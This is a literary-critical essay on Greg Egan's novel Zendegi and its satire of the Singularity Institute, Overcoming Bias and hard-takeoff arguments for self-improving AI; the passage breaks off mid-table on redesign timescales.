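# The Satire of the Singularity Institute in Greg Egan's Zendegi, and the Rationalist Response

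## Greg Egan, Zendegi and the Singularity Institute in 2010

*Zendegi* is a science fiction novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan, published by Gollancz in London in June 2010. Most of the book concerns Iran, virtual reality and a dying father, but it also features Nate Caplan, a blogger who wants to be the first person copied into a computer, and the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which takes a billionaire's money to build a godlike machine. Many readers saw in them the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a real non-profit, along with its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Overcoming Bias, a blog he had written for. Yudkowsky was a great admirer of Egan. The argument over whether the mockery was fair began on the blogs of the people mocked, and a later Egan story revived it.

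Egan, born in Perth in 1961, has a BSc in mathematics. He worked as a programmer, mostly supporting medical research, and has written full-time since 1992, as he told Russell Farr in the *Piffle interview* (1997). He is known largely for fiction in which people live as software. In *Permutation City*, a few people wake up as computer copies of themselves and are distressed by it. *Diaspora* depicts a whole civilisation that has lived as software for nine hundred years and considers it normal.

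Scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person as software is usually called uploading, though Egan called it "scanning". In a 1998 interview with Marisa O'Keeffe, he described what it would require. Somebody would have to find the trillions of connections between billions of neurons, measure the strength of each one, and perhaps work out which genes were active in every cell. The medical scanners of the day were far from able to do this. He thought that even after computers became fast enough to run a copy of a human being, the scan might not be possible for another fifty years. He was more confident that he would live to see conscious software of some kind, which worried him because programmers might create it without realising and cause it a great deal of suffering.

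This caution did not put off the transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. In 2008 the critic Russell Blackford, interviewing Egan for the magazine *Aurealis*, described him as something of an icon to them.

### The plot and the failed copy

The novel has two parts, one set in 2012 and the other in 2027–28. In the first, Martin Seymour, an Australian journalist, goes to Tehran to cover a parliamentary election from which the authorities have barred most of the opposition. The vote is uneventful, but then someone uses a mobile phone to photograph a high-ranking politician and a woman who is not his wife at the scene of a car accident. The protests that follow bring down the regime.

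Nasim Golestani watches all this from the United States, where she has lived in exile since the regime executed her father. She works at MIT on software that imitates the part of a zebra finch's brain that produces song. In a scene on Egan's *Zendegi* web page, she plays the program's output through her computer, and an annoyed colleague asks who has taken the bird out of the animal house. She hopes to join the Human Connectome Project, a plan to map the wiring of the human brain, but the government cancels the funding, and she goes home to help rebuild Iran.

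Fifteen years later Nasim is in charge of Zendegi (Persian for "life"), a virtual-reality world that millions of people use for games and business. Bigger competitors threaten it. The brain-mapping project has gone ahead without her and released a draft map, built from scans of thousands of organ donors' brains and meant to help neurologists diagnose disease. Nasim thinks the map could improve Zendegi's background characters, called proxies, which follow scripts and fail when a player does something the scriptwriter did not foresee. A proxy that ran on a working piece of simulated brain might handle the unexpected.

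Nasim's method is side-loading. She starts with a generic brain model, puts a living person in an MRI scanner, gives them something to think about, and trains the model until it responds as that person does. Her first success is Ashkan Azimi, captain of the national football team, who replays matches in his head while the scanner records him. Virtual Azimi moves on the pitch like the real one, and fans flock to play alongside him. Nasim is sure that he is not conscious. An upload would carry over everything in a person's head, including things nobody had thought to look for, whereas side-loading captures only what the scanning sessions bring out. That is enough for a footballer in a game, but the difference matters for the rest of the book.

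Martin wants it to do much more. He has married an Iranian activist, Mahnoosh, and they have a six-year-old son, Javeed, who loves going on adventures in Zendegi with his father. Mahnoosh dies in a car crash. Martin then learns that he has cancer and will probably not live to raise Javeed. He asks Nasim for a Virtual Martin who can keep talking to the boy inside the game. Nasim agrees in secret and scans him while prompting him with pictures and memories. Meanwhile, clerics are denouncing Virtual Azimi. The Cis-Humanist League objects for a different reason, arguing that it is wrong to make conscious software that has no control over its own life.

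Martin tests his proxy, Virtual Martin, before he will leave his son Javeed with it. He enters Zendegi disguised as Javeed and misbehaves on purpose. Virtual Martin overreacts badly, and Martin is appalled. After Martin's death, Nasim decides that the League was right. She still thinks uploading a whole person is a noble aim, but she objects to forcing a cut-down remnant of one into a machine because that is all the technology can yet manage. *Egan: Zendegi*, by the blogger Wyrd Smythe, quotes the novel's last line, "If you want to make it human, make it whole."

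*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) uses Egan's word to describe a chatbot built by giving a language model a book-length list of facts about someone, which the person then corrects. The paper credits Egan but gets the novel's ending wrong. In its account, Martin adjusts his model until nobody could distinguish it from the original. Smythe says the attempt fails, and the critic Christian Sauvé, in his review *Zendegi, Greg Egan*, warns readers of Egan's earlier novels not to expect an optimistic finish.

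Sauvé goes further and calls the book a pessimistic contradiction of Egan's previous work. Smythe considered that reading too, but decided that Egan was writing about how hard uploading is, without giving up on it. Egan's interviews support Smythe's reading. Just after finishing the novel, he told David Conyers in *Albedo One* (2009) that it might be absurd to imagine people uploading themselves within a hundred years, but that it was equally absurd to suppose humanity could flourish for ten thousand years and never manage something as good. So although Egan makes fun of Caplan, who wants to be first in line for the full procedure, he shares Caplan's eventual goal.

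The opening chapter sets this up when Martin, who is leaving Sydney, has two weeks to turn 240 LPs into computer files. He adjusts the recording level on the first album, checks that it suits the next six, and records the rest without checking. On the plane he discovers that about a third of the tracks crackle. His neighbour, an engineer, explains that the level was too high for the louder records, so the sound card cut the tops off the waves, and no later adjustment can restore them. He compares this to a scanned book in which the software has misread the heroine's name throughout. Letson, in *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan* (2010), identifies the engineer's next speech as the theme of the whole novel. The engineer believes that a new kind of world is close, but he tells Martin that if we gaze at the wonders ahead and forget where we are standing, we are "going to trip and fall flat on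 our faces, over and over again". Virtual Martin turns out to be another bad copy made in a hurry, though its maker had good reasons to hurry.

### The institute and the two blogs

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. "Singularity" here means the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to foresee. The sceptics' encyclopedia RationalWiki includes a short history of the institute in its article *LessWrong*. The article is scathing about the community around Yudkowsky, but for the dates and aims it relies on the institute's own tax filings and web posts. According to the filing for 2000, which it quotes, the institute's purpose was to "create a friendly, self-improving artificial intelligence".

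Most of the vocabulary that Egan went on to parody builds on that phrase. "Self-improving" refers to a seed AI, a program of modest initial ability designed to improve its own design. If it works, the result is recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a more capable successor. This need not be fast. The gains could shrink at every step, or the process could take decades. Hard takeoff is the further claim that AI would go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in hours to weeks. Yudkowsky's readers came to call this "FOOM".

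Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as it changes itself. Keeping them good is the difficult part, since a program that can rewrite its own code might also rewrite its goals, or garble them by accident. Together with the ideas of a seed AI and a fast takeoff, this explains why the institute's supporters felt such urgency. If a takeoff lasts a few days, nobody will have time to fix a mistake halfway through, so the goals have to be right in the seed AI. A person who expects slow progress has much less reason to give money now.

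Overcoming Bias, a blog that began in 2006, had a different subject from the institute's. It covered errors in human judgement and how to correct them. Yudkowsky wrote there with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Both were interested in the far future, but they disagreed about AI. Hanson doubted the hard takeoff, and the two argued about it at length on the site in late 2008. *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, the LessWrong post that brought the satire to the community's attention in 2010, ties Hanson to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and only Yudkowsky to the Singularity Institute. It would therefore be a mistake to treat Overcoming Bias as the institute's mouthpiece, though an outsider could easily do so, given how much Yudkowsky posted there.

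LessWrong was much closer to the institute, which hosted the site. Yudkowsky started it early in 2009 as a community blog, where readers could post as well as comment, and Overcoming Bias carried on as Hanson's. In its filing for 2009, the institute described LessWrong's purpose as introducing biases and rationality to people thinking about where to give money and how to make powerful AI safe for humans. LessWrong brought in recruits and donations. Many of its first readers came from Overcoming Bias, and others from the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, where transhumanists had been talking since about the 1990s. The people around the two blogs call themselves rationalists, a label that has little to do with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz.

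RationalWiki interprets the site's emphasis on rationality as a way to attract people who would have balked at talk of an AI apocalypse. The institute's tax filing shows that it saw the two subjects as connected, but not that anyone was hiding one behind the other. RationalWiki also concedes that the essays on reasoning are often good, whatever their author's other interests.

### When Egan wrote it

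Egan could only satirise what he had seen by the time he finished *Zendegi*, and his own statements date the writing fairly well. He began the novel early in 2008 (Egan, 2009, *Iran Trip Diary*). By October of that year, when he flew to Tehran to check his locations, he had already drafted protest scenes from maps and accounts of earlier demonstrations. He was about a third of the way through when he gave the *Aurealis* interview, which Blackford's blog post *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) dates to 2008. In the French edition (2012), the second part begins on page 135 and the afterword on page 369, so the part set in 2012 also ends roughly a third of the way through. If Egan wrote the book in order, most of the material set in 2027–28 dates from the months after the interview.

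In the same interview, Egan was already mocking the idea of a seed AI that rewrites itself into omnipotence. The Bootstrap Project thus grew out of something he was thinking about while drafting the novel, and he did not get it from LessWrong, which did not yet exist.

Egan had just finished *Zendegi* when he gave his 2009 interview to *Albedo One*, and he named it as his new favourite among his novels. In June 2009, three years before the uprising in the novel, huge crowds marched in Tehran against the result of a presidential election. Egan's biggest worry had been that nobody would believe in a strong democracy movement as early as 2012. The opening chapter mentions the unrest of 2009 and the protesters' question about where their votes had gone, so he must have revised it after that June. The blog review *Zendegi by Greg Egan* (2011) mentions that he also wrote an afterword about where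 events had departed from his story. He could have added a late joke about LessWrong too, but the name of Caplan's blog, Overpowering Falsehood, points to the older site, Overcoming Bias.

Some of what people now associate with the institute happened too late to have influenced the novel. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. A LessWrong member posted it in July 2010, about a month after *Zendegi* went on sale in Britain, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments.

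## Nate Caplan, the blogger who wants to be uploaded first

Caplan has a small part in the novel. The synopsis on Egan's website, last revised three months before publication, covers Martin, Nasim and the trouble over Zendegi's software characters, but doesn't mention Caplan. He first appears on Nasim's doorstep in the part set in 2012, and returns in 2027–28, once her work has become useful to him.

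### The offer on the doorstep

In the first scene, a stranger at the door checks that he is speaking to Nasim, shakes her hand and introduces himself as Nate Caplan. When she looks puzzled, he explains that his IQ is 160, he is in perfect physical and mental health, and he can pay her half a million dollars on the spot. *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* reproduces most of what follows. Caplan tells her that "when you've got the bugs ironed out, I want to be the first", and makes clear that he means the full procedure, with whole brains scanned at high resolution and every synapse recorded. He asks for her email address, but she refuses and leans on the door. As it closes, he pants that she can always reach him through his blog, Overpowering Falsehood dot com, "the number one site for rational thinking about the future".

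At this point Nasim, a junior scientist, is trying to get a computer to sing like a finch. By Egan's own estimate, the human scan Caplan wants could be decades away. Caplan is offering her cash for a place in a queue that does not exist yet, and she has no power to give him one. He treats uploading as a hot investment, in which he only has to get in early and other people will do the work.

His line about the bugs is also inconsistent. If the bugs are gone by the time Caplan is scanned, someone else must have been scanned while they were still there, and that person was first. He wants to be first without taking the risk. One LessWrong reader who had finished the book credited him with a very high tolerance for risk, which is hard to reconcile with this line. Fifteen years later, Martin is scanned while the bugs are still there, and he does it because he is dying.

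Caplan is the only source for his credentials, and his IQ and blog have no bearing on whether a neuroscientist should scan him. The blog's name, "Overpowering Falsehood", is a good joke that is easy to miss. Egan adapted it from "Overcoming Bias", a fairly modest title, since a bias is a fault in one's own thinking and a person might fail at the slow work of overcoming it. Egan's version sounds boastful because it suggests that the errors belong to other people and that the blogger will crush them.

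### Fifteen years later

By 2027 Nasim is running Zendegi and has a method that partly works. T. S. Miller, who reviewed the novel for the online magazine Strange Horizons in 2010, describes Caplan as a millionaire who tries to enlist Nasim and her work in a personal quest for transcendence, and adds that the work never comes near the digital immortality he wants. The LessWrong reader who thought him a risk-taker also calls him something close to a corporate villain and mentions that he has a cryonics policy, meaning that he has paid to have his body frozen at death in the hope that someone can revive it. The policy gives him a fallback if the scanner isn't ready in time.

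In *My review of Greg Egan's Zendegi at H+ Magazine*, the transhumanist blogger Prisco (2011) writes that Martin and Nasim only want Virtual Martin to be a believable emulation for Javeed, but that others support the project because they see it as a step towards uploading and their own immortality. Prisco doesn't name these supporters, but Caplan fits the description well. If he is one of them, that would explain why Nasim has to deal with him.

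In a passage that a reader later copied out on a forum, Nasim is trying to persuade Caplan. Her first approach has failed, and she wonders how to get through to someone whose whole view of the world comes from "tenth-rate science fiction". She sees no use in appealing to his empathy, since he probably believes that being orphaned at six only makes you try harder than everyone else "to reach the top of your class in space academy".

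The age points to Javeed, who is six and about to lose his second parent. Nasim is almost certainly thinking of him, and she is deciding that his situation will not move Caplan. This is the harshest part of the portrait, because it makes Caplan a man who has read many stories about orphans and learned nothing from them about what it is like to be one. But this is Nasim's guess at what Caplan "probably" believes. She has disliked him since he tried to keep her door open, and he never gets to answer her.

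The insult is also slightly odd in a science fiction novel, and odder if its target is Yudkowsky. He had called Egan's *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written, and said that *Diaspora* had affected his whole train of thought about the Singularity. A space academy belongs to an older kind of adventure story, in which a gifted cadet succeeds through effort and grief passes quickly, so Egan presumably did not have his own books in mind.

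### Caplan and the Bootstrap Project

Caplan is the Bootstrap Project's rival, as one LessWrong commenter who had read the novel pointed out. He is easy to mistake for its spokesman because the book mocks both and both sound like they come from the same online subculture.

The rest of the evidence supports him. According to Strange Horizons, the Project competes for funds with the Human Connectome Project, a brain-mapping effort, and Caplan's hopes depend on brain mapping. He wants his existing mind copied, while the Project wants to build a new, godlike one that will deal with death along with everything else. In the novel, both camps court the same sort of patron. The elderly billionaire Churchland first listens to people who promise him what Caplan wants, a digital resurrection by uploading, and then leans towards the Project because its artificial God would make such problems trivial.

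Nasim sees little difference between Caplan and the Project. She thinks the uploaders' habit of dismissing "mere technical problems" made the Project's far larger promise seem like only a small leap to Churchland. On that account, Caplan and the Project are competitors with the same fault, though Caplan's is milder because brain scanning at least exists.

### Whom Egan was mocking

The reference to Overcoming Bias is transparent, as *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* says. But two people were prominent on that blog, and they disagreed about exactly the things that divide Caplan from the Project.

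The case that Caplan is modeled on Yudkowsky rests mostly on his manner. A hostile commenter on Hanson's blog complained that Yudkowsky liked to talk about his IQ and claimed to be above the 99.99th percentile. Caplan announces at the door that his IQ is 160, which is about what a parodist would pick, since on the usual scale it is the 99.997th percentile, or about one person in thirty thousand. But Yudkowsky was not rich and his institute lived on donations, whereas Caplan hands money out. Yudkowsky also planned to write a seed AI, so he had no need to pester a woman who studied finches. Nearly everyone assumes that the Bootstrap Project stands for Yudkowsky's institute, which makes it awkward for Caplan, the project's rival, to stand for Yudkowsky too.

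That awkwardness led another LessWrong reader to suggest Robin Hanson as the model for Caplan. On this reading, the rivalry exaggerates the real disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether a hard takeoff was likely and whether anyone needed to work on Friendly AI. Other details also fit Hanson. Overcoming Bias was his blog after Yudkowsky left to start LessWrong, he had been writing about uploading since the 1990s, and he had a colleague in the economics department at George Mason University named Bryan Caplan. The cryonics policy fits both men, since both had signed up and urged the blog's readers to do the same.

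The weak point in the case for Hanson is that he was interested in uploads largely as an economist, asking how copying workers would affect wages and growth, whereas Nate Caplan is eager to be uploaded himself. Hanson was also a salaried professor, so the half a million dollars fits him no better than it fits Yudkowsky.

The dates also complicate the argument from rivalry. If Egan wrote the book in order, he probably wrote the doorstep scene before Hanson and Yudkowsky had their long argument about takeoff. Overcoming Bias carried a great many posts by Yudkowsky in the first half of 2008. Egan may have started from the general tone of the site and only later, if at all, noticed that its two main writers disagreed. Or he may have needed the rivalry for the plot. A novel about brain scanning needs a customer for the scans, and that customer can hardly be someone who thinks an AI will make scans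 unnecessary.

The surname is almost the only evidence that Nate Caplan is based on Bryan Caplan. Bryan Caplan has argued against Hanson that a computer copy of you would not be you, so he would have no reason to pay for one. The name may still be a deliberate nod to Hanson's department. But Egan also named the billionaire Churchland, a surname he shares with the well-known philosophers of mind Paul and Patricia Churchland, and he has nothing in common with them beyond the subject of minds. Egan may have chosen "Caplan" in the same way, as a name associated with the topic, without basing the character on Bryan Caplan.

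Caplan's first name cannot come from Nate Soares, though he may seem the more obvious source to people reading the book now. Soares ran the institute for years and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, but he joined in 2014, four years after *Zendegi* came out and after the institute had become MIRI.

Caplan is most likely a composite. His blog is modelled on Overcoming Bias, and his IQ recalls Yudkowsky as his critics saw him. His interest in uploading over AI is closer to Hanson, and his surname may come from Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had his wealth, which makes him more like the people who might fund a group like the Singularity Institute than the people who worked there. LessWrong readers complained that he was not much like anybody they knew, and he isn't a portrait of any one person. He is a fairly exact mockery of a website's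 self-image, but he can't be identified more confidently than that.

### Caplan and Martin

Egan gives the same technology to two men who want it for different reasons. An aside in *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* suggests that the reader is meant to contrast Caplan's goal of personal survival with Martin's goal of bringing up his son. The scenes support this reading. Caplan is healthy, has no reason to hurry, and insists on a copy of every synapse. He goes to a stranger's house and offers money. Martin is dying and will accept whatever a scanner can capture in the time he has. He turns to a relative of his late wife because no one else can help him, and he wants someone to talk to his young son after he dies.

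Wyrd Smythe notes in his review *Egan* that Javeed took a childhood story to heart and has been afraid ever since that his parents will abandon him. Then his mother dies. The novel spends many pages on what losing a parent does to a six-year-old before Nasim imagines Caplan's opinion on the subject, so the reader knows how wrong that opinion would be.

Martin's motives may not contrast so cleanly with Caplan's. Miller, in Strange Horizons, wonders whether Martin is acting only for his son, or whether fear of his own death also drives him to leave at least a digital ghost of himself. The plot description in Publishers Weekly (2010) could support this reading. Martin becomes obsessed with guiding Javeed after his death, and decides that he could die in peace if he could make a proxy of himself, so he would benefit too. Miller also points out that even Martin's closest friends in the country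 where he lives hold different values from his, and that he wants his son raised according to his own. Martin wants this out of love, but also because he wants to keep having a say in his son's upbringing.

The strongest evidence that Martin differs from Caplan is that, when the copy is ready, he judges it as a father would judge a babysitter, by how it treats a child. He doesn't ask whether Virtual Martin is him, or whether some part of him will live on in it. The copy is bad-tempered and fails his test, though a man chiefly interested in his own survival might have preferred it to no copy at all.

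Yet Caplan, for all his vanity, turns out to be right on the technical question. He asked on the doorstep for a whole copy of himself, and by the end Nasim also thinks that nothing less will do. She calls the alternative an "abridged, mutilated person". Egan introduces the idea of abridgement early, when Nasim's lab colleague Mike proposes software that would trim Proust and Melville down to the words readers actually retain, so that busy people could feel just as "Prousty" in two hours as in eight. Virtual Martin is abridged in a similar way.

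## The Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project in the novel

Nasim hears about the Bootstrap Project only on a screen, in the part of the novel set in 2012, when the elderly billionaire Churchland explains why he may fund it. A reader later transcribed most of his speech on a forum, and *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* quotes its central sentences.

Churchland begins by saying he has been invited to fund the Project. Its aim is to build an AI that can analyse itself so well that it would design and build its own successor, with better versions of every skill the original had. The successor would build a third machine, better again, and abilities would rise exponentially. Once the process started, a being of "truly God-like powers" would emerge within weeks, "perhaps within hours". This is a seed AI followed by a hard takeoff, though Churchland uses neither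 term.

The Project tempts Churchland away from the uploaders and their digital resurrection. It can't solve the problems of scanning a brain either, but it promises to build an artificial God that will.

The artificial God will also rule the planet with wisdom and compassion, and put an end to war, disease, unhappiness "and of course, death". Churchland is an old man, so he needs the end of death to come in his lifetime. He has also heard that the machine will probably go on to take apart most of the solar system and turn it into a vast computer that runs on all the energy of the sun. Transhumanists already called such a computer a Matrioshka brain, after the nested Russian dolls, because the design puts shells of computers one inside another around the star. The Earth may survive this, or the machine may rebuild a more perfect Earth inside the computer, and Churchland doesn't seem to mind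 which.

Finally he turns to his country's enemies. He sees no point in fighting the process, and he thinks the alternative would be far worse, because somebody like Al Qaeda might get there first and create a despotic superintelligence.

Egan has a donor, Churchland, give this first account of the Project's case. Churchland keeps saying things like "I am told", and he repeats claims he cannot check. The Project may have put them to him more carefully. His speech is better evidence of what a rich man took away from a sales pitch than of what the Project's theorists believe.

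### Esch's forecast

In another passage that the same reader copied out, set fifteen years later, an interviewer named Bello asks the Project's spokesman, Esch, about its progress. Esch says his colleagues have found "vital clues" by studying data from the Human Connectome Project for a few months, and that these will allow them to build a "Class Three Emergent Godlet" within five years.

That puts the Godlet in about 2032, two decades after Churchland's speech. Churchland had named no year, but he hoped the machine would save him from dying, so he must have expected it sooner. The source of the clues is also a joke, since Esch's people are finding them in the published scans of the Human Connectome Project, the Bootstrap Project's old rival for funds.

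Bello asks what will happen when the Godlet is ready. Esch replies that the Benign Superintelligence will control the whole planet two or three hours later, and that it will then take only seconds to arrange human affairs as well as anyone could. Churchland had allowed for weeks. In fifteen years the Project has produced no machine, but it has become more confident about how fast the machine will take over.

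Bello then points out that computers make mistakes. Esch agrees that this is true of computers "built and programmed by humans", but says every Godlet in the chain will be superior to its predecessor "by definition", in benignity as well as intelligence. He adds that the theoretical groundwork is finished and his colleagues are assembling the last pieces. He concludes that the endpoint "is simply a matter of logic", and that God is coming into being and nobody can dispute or stop it.

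Churchland gives the Project his fortune in the hope of immortality and dies disappointed, according to the review reproduced in *Greg Egan disses stand-ins*. The review also quotes the novel's line that the Project turned five billion dollars into "nothing but padded salaries and empty verbiage". That sum is ten thousand times what Caplan offered Nasim at her door. Spread evenly over the fifteen years between the two broadcasts, it comes to more than 300 million dollars a year.

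### The argument in steps

Put together, the two speeches give an argument for funding the Project:

1. People can build an AI that understands its own design well enough to design and build a better one.
2. Each successor can do the same, so abilities grow exponentially along the chain.
3. The chain takes only weeks or hours to produce a being with godlike powers.
4. Each machine in the chain is more benign than the one before it, as well as more intelligent.
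5. A godlike and benign being will take charge of the planet and abolish war, disease and death.
6. Somebody will build a superintelligence whatever we do, and if an enemy builds it first, it will be a despot.

Conclusion: a person with a fortune to give should give it to the Project now, ahead of slower work such as brain mapping.

Esch supplies the fourth step and Churchland the sixth. Both assert that the takeoff will be fast and end in a perfect world. Churchland draws the conclusion because he has the money.

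Esch's argument rests mostly on the words "by definition", but defining a chain of ever better Godlets doesn't show that anyone can build one. Nasim could define a series of Virtual Martins, each more like Martin than the last, and still have only the bad-tempered one. Even if each machine did improve on the last, the chain might not lead to a god. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the second 150, the third 175, and so on, with each gain half the size of the previous one. Every machine is superior to its predecessor, as Esch requires, but none reaches 200.

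Churchland's version avoids that problem because he says the growth will be exponential. But exponential growth from one machine to the next doesn't determine how long the process takes. If each machine is ten per cent better than the last, the hundredth redesign produces one nearly 14,000 times as able as the original. A hundred redesigns take about four days at an hour each, or about two years at a week each. The claim about weeks or hours therefore depends on how long each redesign takes, and neither man gives a figure or any reason to expect a short one.

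Esch also makes a concession in his reply to Bello without noticing it. He admits that computers built by humans make mistakes, but humans will build the first machine in the chain. If that machine has a mistake in its goals, a faulty machine will design the second one. Someone would have to show that the chain corrects such faults instead of passing them on, but Esch merely rules them out by definition.

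His guarantee is also hard to reconcile with Churchland's fear of Al Qaeda. If self-improving machines automatically become more benign, it shouldn't matter much who builds the first one. But if an enemy could build a despot, benignity depends on the first machine and what its builders put into it. The Project could reasonably answer that its own machine will start out benign and the enemy's won't. Its whole case would then rest on its skill at making the first machine benign, and Esch has nothing to report about that. Churchland also can't find out whether the benign machine would leave the Earth intact.

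### How Egan makes it funny

Nasim usually calls the Project "Bullshit Squared", according to Strange Horizons. The nickname works because "Benign Superintelligence" and "BootStrap" both shorten to BS. "Bootstrap" is also a joke. The word comes from the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps, and in computing it refers to a tiny program loading a much larger one when a machine starts up. Somebody has already written that larger program and stored it on the disk, but the Project's tiny program would have to write the larger one itself.

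Much of the other comedy is religious. Churchland has been promised a resurrection and is now leaning towards a God, and Esch announces that God is coming into being. The narration, which follows Nasim's thoughts, describes the Project's reasoning as the "rickety scaffolding" of a "cyber-eschatologist", which Churchland has mistaken for a cast-iron stairway to heaven. Eschatology is the theology of the end of the world, and Esch's name is probably the start of the word. "Godlet" makes the deity small and slightly cute, and "Class Three" makes it sound like a licence category, though nobody explains the first two classes.

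The setting strengthens the satire. Letson notes that the first part of the novel alternates between the uprising in Iran and Nasim's laboratory. The people in the uprising risk their lives to get rid of rulers who claim to act for God, whereas a billionaire in Nasim's half of the story looks forward to a ruler with godlike powers whom nobody could ever remove, and says there is no point in fighting it. Nasim, whose father the regime executed, has more reason than most viewers to be alarmed. Egan may not have planned the parallel.

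Bello's role is to accept all this. The narration uses the phrase "probed fearlessly" for his mild question about computer errors. The question is a good one, but he drops it as soon as Esch says "by definition". He doesn't ask what happened to the five billion dollars, or why the Project needs another five years if the theory is finished.

Nasim's criticism of the uploaders is more serious than the jokes about God. She says they had got Churchland used to waving away "mere technical problems", a habit she calls intellectually corrosive. A donor who takes difficulty seriously will prefer a modest project that might work to a grand one that probably won't. If he learns to treat every difficulty as a detail, he can compare projects only by what they promise, and a God who abolishes death is a bigger promise than a brain scan. The Project could then win Churchland over without finding any fault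 in uploading.

Nasim isn't a neutral judge, since researchers in her own field want the same money. But her complaint is partly about her own side, because the uploaders were promoting brain scanning, the work she believed in.

### Fraud or self-deception

The review in *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* calls the Project a confidence trick, but adds that it is "possibly self-deluding, it's not clear". Letson seems to take the believers to be sincere. He describes a movement whose members are sure they can set off an evolutionary process leading to a succession of AI deities, and he doesn't suggest that anyone is lying.

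The padded salaries are the best evidence of fraud. Somebody profited from Churchland's money, and the Project produced only talk. The jargon also helps a swindler, since nobody outside the Project can tell whether it is close to a Class Three Godlet or has just missed one. Yet an organisation can overpay its staff and still believe its own claims. Esch also publicly commits himself to a date within five years, a risk that a more cautious fraud would have avoided by staying vague.

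Readers can't tell whether Esch is sincere, because Egan tells the novel from the points of view of Martin and Nasim. They see Esch on a screen, as Nasim does, and never learn what he says to his colleagues after the interview. Churchland's state of mind is easier to judge, because he is deceiving himself whether or not anyone else is deceiving him. He badly wants not to die, and he repeats the claim that death will end as if it were the most obvious item on the list.

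The satire is harder for its targets to dismiss if Esch is sincere, because then honest people have spent five billion dollars on an argument with a central gap. If he is a crook, the Project's bad reasoning is a way to get a rich old man's money, and people who sincerely believe in a hard takeoff can say that he has nothing to do with them. The quoted scenes fit the sincere reading slightly better, because Esch's worst mistakes are errors of logic that he makes openly.

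### Nasim's results

Nasim and the Project both use the published brain scans, and Nasim builds a working virtual footballer from them. Virtual Azimi lacks Azimi's personality, partly because the contract limits what Nasim may copy and partly because, as Strange Horizons points out, brain mapping is far from copying a mind.

She is also hard on her own work. The same review quotes her rueful thought that, to most people, a "digital mosaic of corpse brains that read Dickens" would look about as promising as a car engine based on Galvani's frogs. Luigi Galvani, an eighteenth-century Italian, made dead frogs' legs twitch with electricity, which was a real discovery but a long way from an engine. Esch looks at the same scans and expects a God within five years.

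Nasim's claims are also easy to check. Football fans can play beside Virtual Azimi and go elsewhere if he is no good. Martin can decide after one session with Virtual Martin not to leave his son with it. The Project offers no such trial, because by Esch's schedule the Godlet would be running the planet within two or three hours of its completion.

Christian Sauvé writes in *Zendegi, Greg Egan* that science fiction usually puts an "…and something magical happens…" between the present and a future full of AI, and that Egan chose to write about the messy part in between, with its approximations, shortcuts and compromises. The Project leaves out that middle part. It has a first machine and a God, and Esch is vague about how one leads to the other.

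Egan chose to make the Project fail, so its failure in the novel is no evidence that a real one would. A supporter could also object that Nasim's troubles with copying brains reveal little about how hard it is to build a new kind of mind, since engineers built aeroplanes without copying how birds flap. But Esch can't easily make this objection, because he gets his clues from brain scans.

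## How the satire compares with what the Singularity Institute argued

Churchland's speech starts from an idea older than the Singularity Institute. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines than people can, and that its successors would soon leave us far behind. He called this the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues began *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) with Good's idea and gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. Churchland has heard about the same event but sees it as something to buy into before he dies.

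By then the institute had set out its views at length in three places. Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the kind of design a benevolent AI would need. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic volume that Oxford University Press published in 2008. Late that year he argued about takeoff with Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, and the institute eventually published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky wrote so much of this material that his views and the institute's are hard to tell apart in these years.

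### Weeks, perhaps hours

Churchland expects a godlike being within weeks, or perhaps hours, of the start of the process. Yudkowsky gave nearly the same timescale in the 2008 debate, where he explained that by a "fast" increase in AI capability he meant one that took "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Egan probably didn't copy the phrase, because if he wrote the novel in order, he drafted Churchland's speech before the debate. But the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had already suggested, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years".

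In his chapter for the Oxford volume, Yudkowsky described an AI that thinks millions of times faster than a person. It works out how to design proteins, gets a laboratory to make some, and uses them to build molecular machines that can build more of themselves. He estimated that this would take about a week, most of it spent waiting for couriers. He added that he had only imagined this scenario, and that a smarter mind might find a quicker way.

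Yudkowsky didn't think his case depended on a FOOM taking only a week, though. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions from the debate, he wrote that a FOOM lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson objected in the comments that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. This position is weaker than "weeks or hours" because it depends on good security as well as a capable AI.

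Neither Churchland nor Esch says how long any one redesign will take. Suppose the first takes 12 months and each later one takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time the previous one took. The total is 12 + 12*r* + 12*r*² + …, and if *r* is less than 1, it never exceeds 12/(1 − *r*) months, however many redesigns there are. The table shows how the total varies with *r*.

| Time each later redesign takes | First 100 redesigns | Limit on the total |
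|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 24 months | 24 months |
| 90% as long | 120 months | 120 months |
| 99% as long | about 63 years | 100 years |
| Just as long | 100 years | none |
| 10% longer | about 138,000 years | none |
| Half as long, plus one month of experiments every time | 124 months | none |

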